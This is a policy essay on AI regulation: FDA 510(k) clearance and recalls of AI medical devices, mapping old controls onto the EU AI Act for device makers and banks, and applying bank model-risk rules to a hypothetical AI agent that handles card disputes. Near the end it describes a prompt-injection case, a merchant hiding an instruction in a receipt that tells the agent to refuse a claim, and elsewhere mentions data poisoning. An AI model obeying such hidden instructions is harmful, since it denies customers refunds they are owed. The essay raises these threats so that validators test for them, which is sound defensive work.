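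This can happen even if nobody chooses a lenient margin, because a small study can miss a small loss in performance. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined the public summaries of 691 devices that the FDA authorised up to July 2023. Among the summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300. If a company tests a device on 300 people who have cancer and detects 92% of the cancers, the margin of error is about plus or minus 3 points. If two companies each test their device on a different group of 300, and the true detection rates are 92% and 90%, the margin of error on the difference is about 4.6 points, so the 2-point loss would usually look like chance. Many of the samples in the summaries presumably included healthy people too, which leaves fewer cancers and a wider margin of error. Testing both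 devices on the same scans would narrow it, but the newer company would need access to the older product.

Accuracy need not decline along a real chain of devices, since companies compete on it and many new devices are presumably better than their predicates. But pairwise comparison doesn't prevent a run of small losses. Lin and colleagues warn that incremental risks may accumulate over generations, and Kim calls the same process "predicate creep", but neither measured how far accuracy had fallen along an actual chain. Five typical steps would also take about 11 years, since the median predicate in the 2024 study had been on the market for 2.2 years.

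The remedy is a fixed point of comparison. The FDA's guidance comes close to one in an example about glucose meters, where the maker checks both the new meter and its predicate against an accurate laboratory instrument. This measures both meters reliably, but the new one still passes by matching its predicate, so the standard can fall from one generation to the next. An absolute minimum would prevent this. The FDA can set one through "special controls", requirements that apply to every device of a given type and can include performance standards. Kim reports that the five largest product categories for AI, which hold nearly half of all the AI devices, have no special controls relevant to AI.

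### What the recall record shows

If weak products are authorised, some of them should fail soon after they go on sale. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (*JAMA Health Forum*, August 2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues checked the 950 AI devices then on the FDA's list against the agency's recall database. Sixty devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recall events, counting each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these events. Seventy-nine events (43.4%) occurred within a year of authorisation, about double the rate earlier researchers had reported for 510(k) devices in general.

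The 43.4% is a share of recall events, not the chance that a new device fails, and a few devices had many recalls. The chance that a device had its first recall within a year was about 3.4%.

First recalls still cluster early after allowing for short follow-up. Many of the devices were new, and a device cleared in 2023 could not yet have had a recall in its fifth year, which could make recalls seem to come earlier than they do. Using a standard method that allows for this, Lee and colleagues estimated that 3.4% of devices had their first recall in year one, a further 3.1% over the next two years, and 1.7% over the two after that.

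The reason recalls come early is less clear. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the type of company, the period of clearance and the medical specialty. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds (2.4 to 14.6). Lee and colleagues suggest that the 510(k) process may overlook early failures and that investors may push public companies to launch too soon.

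Both explanations are plausible, but an observational study can't establish either. The FDA's list includes entire scanners in which AI is only one feature. Lin and colleagues, who studied an overlapping set of devices, found recalls for low battery life and for lubricating grease that left artefacts on head scans. A single device accounted for 27 of their 113 recalls. A scanner may well lack a clinical study of its AI feature and also be more prone to mechanical faults. Adjusting for specialty doesn't separate scanners from programs that read their images, because both belong to radiology. Large public companies may also have more units in use, which gives faults more chances to appear, and more staff to report them.

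The data also can't show that the comparison with a predicate was at fault. That would require comparing recall rates for devices with different predicates, such as AI products with AI and non-AI predicates, or devices at the start and end of long chains, which Lee and colleagues did not do. They acknowledge that their validation finding also depends on what companies reported publicly. If a company ran a study but left it out of its summary, the device is counted as having no study.

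### Is cleared AI really untested?

Kim titles his discussion of the 510(k) route "Rubber-Stamping Untested AI" and writes that it requires no testing, clinical or otherwise. Parts of his argument are stronger than that headline. He says a similar design is good evidence of similar behaviour for physical devices, but two neural networks can share a design and training data and still perform differently. In one experiment he cites, researchers retrained BERT, a widely used language model, several times, changing only the random starting values of its last layer, and its accuracy varied by tens of percentage points. Showing that a product has "the same technological characteristics" as its predicate is therefore very weak evidence that the two perform similarly if the shared characteristic is a type of network.

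He also cites a 2022 review of 86 AI systems for reading medical images, all tested on data from outside their original development. On that data, 70 of them did worse. The drop was 5% or less for about half the systems, but it exceeded 20% for a few. This gives direct reason to doubt that a company's internal test results will hold in another hospital.

The claim that the route requires no testing is much weaker. Where the technology differs, the statute requires information demonstrating that the new device is as safe and effective as one already on the market. The FDA decides whether that information must include clinical or scientific data, and Kim thinks the agency seldom requires them. The FDA has said that the AI devices on its list received "a focused review of the devices' overall safety and effectiveness", as quoted in AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled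 medical devices*, but the agency has an interest in describing its own reviews this way. A letter of April 2026, described in Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, is better evidence that reviewers scrutinize submissions. The FDA looked back over several years of clearances in one category of radiology AI and found that it had put every one of those submissions on hold, each time for reasons that included the testing methods or the results.

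Outsiders can verify only a limited amount because they see a summary, not the full file that the FDA sees. Of the 691 summaries that Lin and colleagues read, 368 stated a study design, 323 gave a sample size and 166 reported sensitivity, the share of true cases that a device detects. Almarie and colleagues found that 49 of 168 summaries from 2024 gave both sensitivity and specificity, the share of healthy cases that a device correctly clears. A device may have been tested even if its summary omits the results, but a hospital can't rely on results it hasn't seen.

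The kind of testing is clearer than the amount. Among the 305 summaries that stated when the data were collected, 252 described only retrospective data, typically old images with known diagnoses. Six of the 691 devices had a randomised trial, and three had reported data on patient outcomes. Kim is right that few of these products have evidence from medical practice, though "untested" is an exaggeration. How much that matters depends on the claim being made. Old scans can show that a program finds tumours as often as its predicate does, but not how doctors behave when the program is wrong or whether patients live longer.

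### Harrison.ai's petition

In October 2025 Harrison.ai, whose software reads chest X-rays and brain scans, petitioned the FDA to let some makers skip 510(k) review for later products. The 510(k) route allows evidence about one product to support the clearance of a similar one. Under Harrison.ai's proposal, a clearance would also count in favour of the company that made the product, and therefore of products it had not yet built.

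According to the FDA's notice in the Federal Register (2025), the petition covered four types of radiology software: programs that detect possible abnormalities, programs that help diagnose lesions suspected of being cancer, programs that do both, and triage programs that flag urgent scans. To qualify, a maker of triage software would have needed at least one earlier clearance for triage software. For the other types, one clearance for any of the three would have been enough. Makers would also have had to monitor their products after launch, train users and meet transparency requirements, and all existing special controls would have stayed in force. A company with a cleared detection program could then have launched a diagnostic program without first showing the FDA any test of it.

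According to Carey's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, the petitioner argued for treating these products alike because the special controls for detection and diagnosis are "largely aligned", and cited a partial exemption from 2018 as precedent. Its main concern was the harm caused by delay. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai writes that the United States may be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033 and that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks there. Hospitals abroad can buy software that checks an X-ray for more than 100 findings, while American makers and importers often offer cut-down versions. An X-ray taken at night in a rural hospital may wait a long time to be read. These problems are serious, but they don't bear on whether a company that tested one product well will test the next one well.

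The FDA took comments until 27 February 2026. By law, such a petition is treated as granted if the agency doesn't respond within 180 days, which would have been around 20 April. Most of the more than 45 comments opposed the petition. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) objected that the exemption would cover entirely new products, including ones with a novel architecture, and not just modifications. The American College of Radiology expected most makers to act in good faith but feared "strategically flexible interpretations" by others, according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*.

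The agency refused on 1 April in a 16-page letter to Harrison.ai's consultants, Rubrum Advising, which is public in docket FDA-2025-P-5560. In a passage quoted by Carey, the FDA wrote that "holding a 510(k) clearance may not reflect that a manufacturer is proficient", even in the processes behind its cleared device. The agency added that a company would not necessarily follow the same processes next time. It also explained that detection programs and some diagnostic programs need different tests, because the former have to find abnormalities while the latter score a spot that the doctor has already marked. A new use may also call for different clinical expertise, different patients and a different way of establishing the true diagnosis.

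Another dispute was whether users would notice a fault, which the FDA considers when it decides on exemptions. The petition argued that radiologists can spot problems by looking at the images. The FDA replied that when a program flags a possible cancer on a mammogram, a doctor often can't tell whether the alarm is false without a biopsy, so the patient may be harmed before anyone learns that the program was wrong. The FDA also objected that each maker would have assessed its own risks and chosen its own monitoring plan, and the agency would have had no way to evaluate the plan. *This Week at FDA* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the agency considered the exemption both contrary to the public interest and beyond its legal power.

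The finding about holds came in this letter, and it matters most here because many of the makers already had a clearance for similar software. Harrison.ai argues instead that if every submission runs into trouble, the FDA's expectations "merit a closer look". That is a fair point, and the hold rate alone can't show whether the companies tested badly or the agency asked too much. Since every submission was held up, it also can't show whether experienced makers do better than newcomers. But the petition's argument depended on past clearance being a good sign that the next test would be adequate. Even on Harrison.ai's reading, experienced companies repeatedly failed to anticipate what the FDA would accept, and under the exemption nobody at the agency would have examined those tests before launch.

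After the refusal, Harrison.ai endorsed some narrower changes from the public comments. One would give more weight to clinical data from abroad. This reuse is sensible if the maker can show that the patients, scanners and disease patterns are similar enough. Another would let tests of the software alone replace studies in which several radiologists read the same set of cases. Harrison.ai justifies this by saying that clinicians routinely check the AI's recommendations. But the software's accuracy can differ from the accuracy of a doctor using it, and Kim cites evidence that bad recommendations lead doctors into errors. Testing only the software would mean assuming that clinicians catch its mistakes, which a study with readers can measure.

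### Approving changes in advance

The FDA suggested that makers could achieve some of the petition's aims with an existing tool, the *predetermined change control plan*. A maker that significantly changes a cleared device ordinarily needs a new 510(k). If the maker specifies future changes in a plan in its original application, and the FDA authorises the plan, it can make those changes without applying again. For instance, a company might plan to retrain a cancer detector on images from new scanners, and commit to releasing the new version only if it finds at least 92% of the cancers in a fixed test set.

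Unlike the exemption, this lets the FDA judge the checking method before anyone relies on the result. It can also prevent the gradual decline described above if every version must meet the original standard. A plan that let each update be 2 points worse than the last would allow the same decline within a single product, with no review between updates.

Almarie and colleagues found the plans in only 28 of 2024's 168 devices (16.7%), and 15 of those 28 were in radiology. They suggest that manufacturers were unsure how to put the plans into practice and that the FDA's expectations were still new, so the share may have risen since.

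Harrison.ai welcomed the suggestion but said the plans don't solve its problem, which is the amount of evidence the FDA wants for software that looks for many conditions at once. Its American clearances cover 13 uses, far short of the 100 or more findings it thinks such software should assess. A plan suits changes that a company can define and design a test for in advance. Dozens of new diagnoses, each with its own patients and its own way of confirming the correct diagnosis, look more like new products.

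## One file for two laws: mapping old controls onto the EU AI Act

In the EU, an AI product is often subject to two laws. Software that reads mammograms must meet both the medical device rules and the AI Act, and a bank's credit-scoring model must meet both banking law and the AI Act. The company already has a file of tests, procedures and records for the older law, and it has to work out how much of that file also satisfies the AI Act. A common tool for this is a *requirement mapping*, a table that pairs each new requirement with the existing control or test said to meet it.

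Companies still have time to do this properly. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities were late. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

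Some systems may never need a mapping. If a company puts a system on the market or into use before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. A bank that starts using a credit model in November 2027 could keep it for years without meeting the new requirements. But lenders refit their models regularly, and it isn't clear when a refit counts as a significant change in design.

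### Filling in the table

A mapping needs a separate row for each demand in Article 10 of the Act, which covers data. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, developers must attend to where the data came from and what the data are supposed to measure. The data must also be sufficiently representative, and developers must examine them for biases likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. If a bank enters its existing data policy beside a single row called "data quality", the policy may cover the origin of data thoroughly but leave out discrimination altogether, and the row would not show the gap.

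Next, the bank notes what harm each requirement is meant to prevent and who would suffer it. It then records what the existing test measured, on which people, when, and on which version of the model. A title such as "annual model review" is not enough. The bank needs these details to judge how well the test fits the requirement, which it does by checking the five premises behind any reuse of an old result.

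In a *full match*, the existing evidence fully meets the new requirement, and someone can explain why. In a *partial match*, the evidence meets only part of the requirement, and the table has to state what is missing and who will supply it. A match *in name only* pairs a requirement with a test that has the same heading but examines something else, so the requirement effectively has no evidence even though its cell is filled in.

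Because the two laws share a lot of vocabulary, it is easy to match requirements that have only a name in common. The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group gives an example in MDCG 2025-6, its guidance on how device law and the AI Act fit together (MDCG, 2025). Both laws require traceability, but under device law a maker must be able to follow each device through the supply chain, while the AI Act requires automatic logs of what the software did. Even a complete record of which hospital received which scanner won't help explain why a scanner's software missed a tumour.

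"Validation" is even more likely to mislead, because the AI Act doesn't use the word as banks and device makers do. In the Act, developers use "validation data" to assess and tune a model while they are building it, and "testing data" to check it independently before sale. A device maker that files its clinical validation study under "validation data" has put it in the wrong row. Filing the tuning data under "testing data" would do more harm, because a model tends to score better on data used to tune it.

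If the table has only two columns, for the requirement and the control, all three kinds of match look the same, and a manager who counts the filled cells will conclude that the company has covered everything. Adding a column for why the control matches and another for what it leaves uncovered makes the difference visible, and it is hard to write a convincing reason for a match in name only.

A company should also start from the new requirements and look for tests that address each one. If it starts from its existing tests and finds a requirement for each, the table will look complete but leave out any requirement that no test addresses.

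### Medical devices

Article 8(2) of the Act lets device makers keep a single file. According to the European Commission's *Article 8* page, they may include the tests, reports and documents that the AI Act requires in the documentation and procedures they already have under product law. The stated aims are consistency, less duplication and a lighter burden. But the same paragraph makes the company responsible for full compliance with every applicable requirement, so combining the files doesn't turn an old test into evidence for a new duty.

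MDCG takes the same position. Its guidance, which the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board also endorsed, isn't binding, but OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) still listed it as current in August 2026. The guidance strongly encourages makers to use the option in Article 8(2), but says their devices must fully comply with both laws because the device rules deal with the risks of medical software and "do not explicitly address risks specific to AI systems".

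A company with software that looks for skin cancer in photographs may already have run a clinical study for the device rules, on patients like those who will use the product. That study probably contains most of what the company needs to show accuracy under the AI Act. It only partly meets the Act's data requirements, which also cover the photographs used to train the software. The study's patients could represent the public well even if most of the training photographs showed pale skin. A large enough study would reveal any resulting difference in performance, but only if someone compared the results by skin colour.

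The company would have to add other checks from scratch. MDCG reads the AI Act as requiring validation to verify that the system does not infringe fundamental rights, which a clinical study isn't designed to examine. The company also has to build in automatic logging and examine threats such as *data poisoning*, where an attacker tampers with the training data to change how the software behaves.

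Roughly, MDCG's guidance is that makers can treat human oversight as part of their existing risk controls, such as a "stop" button, but they have to work out what kind of oversight the risk calls for. With a highly autonomous surgical robot, letting someone interrupt a critical step might endanger the patient. A test showing that the button halts the machine only partly covers the oversight requirement, because it doesn't show that the surgeon can tell when to press the button or that stopping is safe at that moment.

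Medical AI is high-risk under Annex I only if device law already requires an independent certifier, called a notified body, to assess the product. That body checks the AI Act's requirements in the same assessment, so it can review the device maker's mapping. For many medium-risk devices, though, notified bodies examine the technical files of only a representative sample before issuing a certificate, and MDCG confirms that sampling will continue under the AI Act. A device outside the sample could go on sale before anyone outside the company has read its mapping.

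### What banks are excused from

For banks, the Act goes further and treats some duties as already met. A company that develops a high-risk system, which the Act calls the *provider*, must have a quality management system, a documented set of policies and procedures with at least 13 elements. Under Article 17(4), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 17* page, a bank fulfils this duty by complying with the internal governance rules in EU financial law. The bank still needs the risk management system the Act prescribes, a system for monitoring the model after release, and procedures for reporting serious incidents.

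This is a legal shortcut, and banks' governance rules may not fully match the Act's requirements. One of the other ten elements is a set of procedures for managing data, including how staff label them. Banks don't have to show that their governance rules cover labelling, because legislators decided to accept those rules as a substitute. The exceptions seem well chosen, because they are the elements through which a bank would most likely learn that its model was harming borrowers. Governance rules written to keep banks sound have less reason to cover that harm.

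Article 17(4) excuses a bank from setting up separate *procedures* for data management. Article 10 sets requirements for the data itself and has no exemption for banks. A hurried reader could easily miss this difference and write a single row, "data: covered by Article 17(4)", which would mark both duties as done.

Monitoring is confusing for a similar reason. The Act separates the provider of a system from the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it, and a bank that builds its own scoring model is both. As a deployer, the bank meets its duty to monitor the system by following financial governance rules, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. As a provider, it must set up the monitoring required by the AI Act itself, because provider monitoring is one of the three exceptions. Deployers must also suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk, as the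 Act defines it, and must report serious incidents. These duties appear in the same subparagraph as the monitoring duty, but the exemption refers only to "the monitoring obligation", so a bank would be unwise to assume it covers them too.

The Act's preamble, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, describes the concessions on quality management and monitoring as "limited derogations" to avoid overlaps. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which helps to harmonise bank supervision across the EU, mapped the Act against EU banking and payments law and published a factsheet on 21 November 2025. It found no significant contradictions, according to Bird & Bird's *Recent developments on the interplay between AI and financial institutions*.

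This finding is weaker than it may sound, although banks will find it reassuring. Two laws contradict each other only if obeying one means breaking the other. They can be compatible because they cover different things, in which case complying with the first is no evidence of complying with the second.

The EBA also identified duties for which banks get no exemption even though banking law already covers the subject. These include data governance, human oversight and cybersecurity. Here a bank has to do the matching itself. For a bank that builds its own credit model, the rows might begin like this:

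| AI Act duty | What EU banking law already requires | What may be left over |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance (Article 10) | Data behind the bank's capital models must represent its actual borrowers | Examining the data for bias against groups of applicants |
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Staff must review the ratings that capital models assign | Giving reviewers the training and authority to correct a wrong refusal |
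| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | Banks must secure and test their computer systems | Protecting the model itself, for instance against data poisoning |

The first two entries in the middle column come from the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation and apply to banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The third comes from the Digital Operational Resilience Act. All three rows are partial matches that a bank could easily mistake for full ones. In the first row, both laws require "representative" data, but the banking rule concerns people who got a loan, while the AI Act concerns everyone the system will be used on, including applicants the bank rejects.

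Nobody outside the bank has to approve these entries before it uses the model. Unlike most medical AI, credit scoring goes through internal control, in which the provider checks its own compliance without a notified body.

### A credit model that is right on average

Suppose a bank's model gives each of 10,000 applicants a 5% chance of default. The bank lends to all of them and waits to see who repays. The applicants belong to two groups, which the model doesn't distinguish.

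| Group | Applicants | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 | 450 | 480 | 5.3% |
| B | 1,000 | 50 | 20 | 2% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 500 | 500 | 5% |

The model passes a check on the whole portfolio because the predicted and actual totals agree exactly. But it predicts 2.5 times the actual risk for group B and slightly understates the risk for group A.

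The bank might not notice the error because it still breaks even. Suppose each loan is for €10,000 and the bank loses €6,000 whenever a borrower defaults. At a 5% default rate, it has to charge each borrower €300 to cover its expected losses. The correct charge for group B would be €120, so each of its 1,000 members pays €180 too much, or €180,000 in total. The correct charge for group A would be €320, so each of its 9,000 members pays €20 too little, which also comes to €180,000. Group B subsidises group A, and the bank has no financial reason to look for the error until a competitor notices that group B is cheap to lend to.

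The portfolio check is a reasonable test for its original purpose. Bank capital rules exist mainly to ensure that a bank can survive its losses, which protects depositors and the financial system. Total losses matter most for this, and the model predicted the total correctly. A good validator would probably also break the results down, but most likely by loan type or risk grade, because those matter to the bank.

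The AI Act focuses on the person being scored. Besides the examination for bias, Article 10 requires data with suitable statistical properties for the groups of people on whom the bank will use the system. Under Article 13, as the European Commission reproduces it, the instructions for a high-risk system must give its performance for specific groups "when appropriate". The portfolio check belongs in the mapping's row for accuracy, where it is at least a partial match. It would not test for discrimination if listed in that row, because it gives the same result however the 500 defaults divide between the two groups.

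These provisions require the provider to look for bias, but none of them limits how far a model may overstate one group's risk. Whether the bank has broken the law also depends on who is in group B. The bank may have a serious problem if the groups differ by sex or ethnic origin, but it may just have a poor model if group B consists of people who bank by phone. The bank cannot always fix the model by adding group membership as an input, since setting prices by ethnic origin would itself be discrimination. It may have to find out what makes group B safer, such as steadier incomes, and measure that for everyone.

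### Testing by group

The bank can't produce the table above from its old files if it never recorded which group each applicant belonged to. EU data protection law generally forbids it to process data on characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion or health. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council added Article 4a, which lets providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias. The article took effect well before the high-risk rules, so a bank can start testing now.

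The conditions are strict. The bank must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work. It must restrict and document access, not share the data with other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. These are sensible protections for applicants, but they could make the test hard to repeat. An outside reviewer a year later may find only the bank's summary of the results. Before deleting the data, the bank should therefore record its method and the full figures for each group in a form that identifies nobody.

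A test sample can also be large enough for the whole portfolio but too small for one group. In the example, group B had 20 defaults among 1,000 people, which would almost never happen by chance if the true rate were the 5% that the model predicted. With a tenth of the data, the bank would see 2 defaults among 100 people, and a group with a true rate of 5% would have 2 or fewer about 12% of the time. If the bank found no significant difference in this smaller sample, it couldn't honestly enter that result in its mapping as evidence that the model treats both groups alike.

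Public bodies that enforce equality law can request the documentation if they need it for their work. Since the 2026 amendments, they do so through the authority that supervises the AI system, which must respond without undue delay. These bodies may well be the first outsiders to read the mapping with group B in mind. But they need a reason to ask, and a rejected applicant who sees only their own refusal is unlikely to provide one.

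### The argument against duplicate files

Companies have a good case for keeping one file. According to the 2026 amendments, the Act created a heavier compliance burden than expected, and overlapping supervision could lead to inconsistent interpretation and enforcement. Banks also have political support. The European Parliament adopted a resolution on AI in finance on 25 November 2025, four days after the EBA's factsheet. Bird & Bird report that both documents stress avoiding unnecessary regulatory burden.

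Keeping a single file can improve safety as well as save money. With two files on the same system, an engineer may record a fault in the device file but forget to update the AI Act file, leaving anyone who relies on the second file with an outdated picture of the risk. A small company that spends its time copying documents between formats also has less time for testing.

The usual reply is that the two laws protect different people, or protect the same people from different harms. The European Parliament and Council make a version of this argument in the preamble to the amendments, where they say the high-risk requirements complement product law without duplicating it because they address risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour. In the credit example, bank capital rules protect depositors from a bank that underestimates its losses, while the AI Act protects applicants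 from a bank that overestimates their risk. The distinction is less clear in practice, because EU consumer credit law also requires lenders to check that borrowers can afford their loans, although that check wouldn't reveal the problem in group B either.

The companies are right that the bank can keep the portfolio check and the comparison by group in one document, with one owner and one version record. This would avoid all the copying, but the reply is right that the bank would still have to run the second test. Companies overreach only when they argue that they have nothing more to test because the subject already appears in the file.

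Sometimes the older law does offer the same protection, and the amendments now provide for this. Under a new Article 2(13), the Commission can limit specific AI Act duties for regulated products where product law gives equivalent or higher protection, as long as the overall level of protection doesn't fall. The Commission must specify the systems, duties and conditions by 2 August 2027, and publish guidelines on combining the two sets of requirements by 1 August 2027. As with California's rule on federal incident reports, a public body makes the comparison before any company can rely on it. The provision covers products such as medical devices, but not credit scoring.

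Legislators instead exempted machinery from the direct application of most of the Act and told the Commission to write corresponding AI requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. Makers of AI-enabled machinery will then have a single main set of rules and won't need to map one law onto the other. The risk of missing a requirement shifts to the Commission, which has to carry over every relevant one.

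The amendments also handle one overlap in a way that banks could copy elsewhere. Before using a credit-scoring system, a deployer must assess its effects on fundamental rights, and it will often have done a data protection impact assessment already. If that assessment meets one of the new obligations, the deployer may now refer to the relevant section or copy it in. Full matches should be more common here than between the AI Act and the capital rules, because both assessments concern the rights of the people whose data the bank uses. A vague match is also harder to defend, because the permission applies to particular obligations and sections, and a bank that had never compared default rates by group would have no section on them to cite.

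## Bank model risk rules applied to AI

The EU's AI Act specifies which of its duties a bank can meet through existing rules. American banks had no such list when they started using AI, but they had long-standing practices for testing models, and many people assumed these would cover AI too. Whether they do depends on their *scope*, meaning which systems they apply to. If a new system fits an old definition, the same validators can put it through the same steps. This saves a lot of work, but regulators designed those steps for the systems they knew at the time.

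Old categories can also draw attention away from a risk. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) gives the example of Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023. Before then, people classed deposits as retail or wholesale, or as core or non-core, and thought this was a good enough guide to how quickly customers might withdraw their money. When customers lost confidence in the bank, those with uninsured deposits rushed to withdraw them, and the usual categories had not identified this group.

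### The 2011 guidance

Bankers know the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) as SR 11-7, the number on its cover letter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the third federal bank regulator, adopted it in 2017.

The Federal Reserve and OCC defined a model as a "quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". The inputs could be qualitative or consist of expert judgement, as long as the output was a number. A credit scoring model clearly fits this definition because it uses facts about an applicant to estimate their probability of default. More qualitative methods fell outside the definition, although the agencies said in a footnote that banks should still subject them to "a rigorous control process".

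Validation had three parts. To assess *conceptual soundness*, validators examined the theory, data and assumptions behind a model. They could, for example, raise every applicant's income by 1% and see whether the scores moved by a sensible amount. In *ongoing monitoring*, which began once the bank was using the model, staff checked that the inputs were still accurate and that nobody had changed the code without approval. They also compared the results with those of other models and studied cases where employees had overridden the model. For *outcomes analysis*, they compared predictions with what happened, for example by checking how many borrowers with a predicted 5% risk of default had defaulted. The agencies wanted banks to review every model at least once a year.

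The regulators also wanted independent people to do most of this work, because effective challenge requires a reason to look for faults, the skill to find them, and the standing to get a model changed.

Finally, each bank was to keep an inventory of all its models. An entry would record the model's purpose, any restrictions on its use, its inputs and outputs, the people responsible, the dates of validation and how long the model should remain valid. The scope of the rules takes effect in practice through this inventory, since validators are unlikely to examine a system that isn't on it.

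### How it became the answer to AI

Banks had spent heavily on these practices and wanted to keep using them. CBA (2025), the retail banks' trade group, told the White House's science office that existing financial regulation was "well-positioned to accommodate AI". Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells compliance products, reassured banks that they "don't have to start from scratch" and listed SR 11-7 first among the foundations for AI governance. Both had a commercial interest in this view, since CBA's members would rather avoid new rules and Wolters Kluwer's customers want compliance to be manageable.

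Regulators also encouraged banks to apply model risk rules to AI. In its *Model Risk Management* booklet for examiners, which it withdrew in April 2026, the OCC asked for controls "commensurate with the level of risk of the function that the AI supports", as quoted by the anonymous site stateofai.pages.dev. That standard applied whether or not the AI met the definition of a model, so a bank couldn't escape scrutiny by arguing that its chatbot didn't.

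The old practices work for much of AI. A machine-learning credit model may be harder to interpret than a traditional one, but it still produces a probability that can be checked against whether the borrower repays or defaults. The doubts concern systems that write text and take actions. GARP (2026), a professional association for risk managers, questioned whether the definition of a model could still accommodate systems that are "dynamic, probabilistic, and increasingly autonomous".

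### An agent that handles disputes

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to handle disputes about debit card payments. The agent runs on a language model that the bank rents from an AI company, and it handles 10,000 disputes a month. When a customer writes that she never made an $84 purchase, the agent looks up the payment and asks her some questions. It then refunds the money, refuses the claim or passes the case to a member of staff.

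This agent may not be a model under the 2011 definition, because its output is a decision and a letter rather than a quantitative estimate. The language model calculates probabilities for the next word, but the bank doesn't use them to estimate anything. If the bank told the agent to add a score from 0 to 100 for how likely the claim was to be genuine, the output would include a quantitative estimate, and the agent would arguably become a model. A bank that wanted a shorter model inventory could therefore leave the score out, though the risk to customers would be the same either way.

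If the bank lists the agent anyway, it has to decide what it is listing, because the agent's behaviour depends on the rented language model, the bank's written instructions, the dispute policy the agent consults and the systems it can operate. In 2011 the agencies wanted a separate entry for any variation that needed its own validation, and changing one sentence of the instructions might create such a variation. The bank would also struggle to state how long the agent will remain valid if the AI company can update the language model at any time.

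### Conceptual soundness

Part of this step carries over unchanged. Validators can check that the bank has defined the agent's purpose, that the dispute policy is current and that the agent can't reach systems it doesn't need.

Sensitivity analysis needs new tests because a written complaint has no income figure to raise by 1%. Validators can instead reword the complaint, translate it, or add spelling mistakes, and see whether the decision changes. They have to compare the decisions case by case. If the choice is between refunding and refusing, two wordings could each produce the right decision in 190 of 200 disputes and still disagree on 20 of them. Accuracy would be 95% for both wordings, but the result would depend on phrasing for one customer in ten.

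Validators also need to test for deliberate manipulation. A dishonest merchant could hide an instruction in a receipt telling the agent to refuse the claim. A credit-scoring model doesn't have this weakness, because an applicant can lie about income but can't use the income field to give the model instructions.

Other parts of the step have no clear meaning for the agent. The agencies wanted validators to assess the choice of variables, but nobody chose a language model's variables the way a statistician chooses income and payment history. They also wanted the development data to be reasonably representative of the bank's portfolio or market. The AI company trained its model on a vast collection of text, which the bank probably can't inspect, and it is hard to say what it would mean for that text to represent a bank's card disputes.

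In the 2011 guidance, the agencies advised banks to rely more on sensitivity analysis and comparisons with other models when a vendor doesn't disclose how its product works, and to monitor results using their own data. This is good advice for the dispute agent, but it means the bank mostly tests behaviour and learns little about whether the design is sound.

### Ongoing monitoring

The bank can verify the agent's process much as it would verify any other software. It can log every system the agent uses, control who may edit the instructions, and confirm that a refund in the letter matches a refund in the account.

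Overrides are a less reliable signal. In 2011 the agencies treated a high override rate as a sign that a model needed revision, which makes sense when a loan officer sees each score, but staff never see most of the agent's decisions. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 disputes in a month and wrongly refuses 300 of them. If one in ten of those customers complains and staff reverse those 30 decisions, the bank records an override rate of 0.3%, even though the agent wrongly refused 3% of disputes. Wrongful refunds would rarely appear in the records, because few people complain about receiving money.

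The bank can fix this by having staff decide a random sample of cases again without seeing what the agent did. If 12 of 400 sampled cases were wrongful refusals, the bank would estimate the wrongful refusal rate at 3%, give or take about 1.7 percentage points. This takes staff time, which the agent was supposed to save, but 400 cases are only 4% of the month's disputes.

The bank also has to detect changes it didn't make. American Banker's June 2026 opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* describes full validation before launch as "nearly impossible" for such tools, partly because vendors update them continuously and users find new purposes for them. This seems too pessimistic for a system with one narrow job. The bank can test the agent on old disputes before launch, ask the vendor for notice of updates, and repeat the test after each one. The piece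 is right, though, that a single validation can't cover later changes to the agent.

### Outcomes analysis

This step fits worst. A borrower either repays a loan or doesn't, and nobody at the bank decides which. In many disputes, however, the bank never learns whether the customer made the purchase. It can use the cases where the merchant produces a signed receipt or the police catch a thief, but those are unlikely to be typical.

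A bank will probably compare the agent's decisions with those of experienced staff. This measures agreement, and staff can be wrong. If they had misread the policy on subscription charges for years and refused 5% of genuine claims as a result, an agent that copied them perfectly would score 100% and repeat every mistake. If the bank then entered this score under "outcomes analysis", it would be relabelling a test that doesn't measure outcomes.

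Back-testing, the usual form of outcomes analysis, compares a forecast with what happened later. It has no clear meaning here because the agent doesn't forecast anything and its own actions affect what happens later. If it tells a customer that her evidence looks weak and she gives up, the bank will record a closed dispute and no refund. The bank could have the agent state the probability that each claim is genuine, then back-test those figures where it later learns the truth. But the agent could give accurate probabilities and still handle customers badly.

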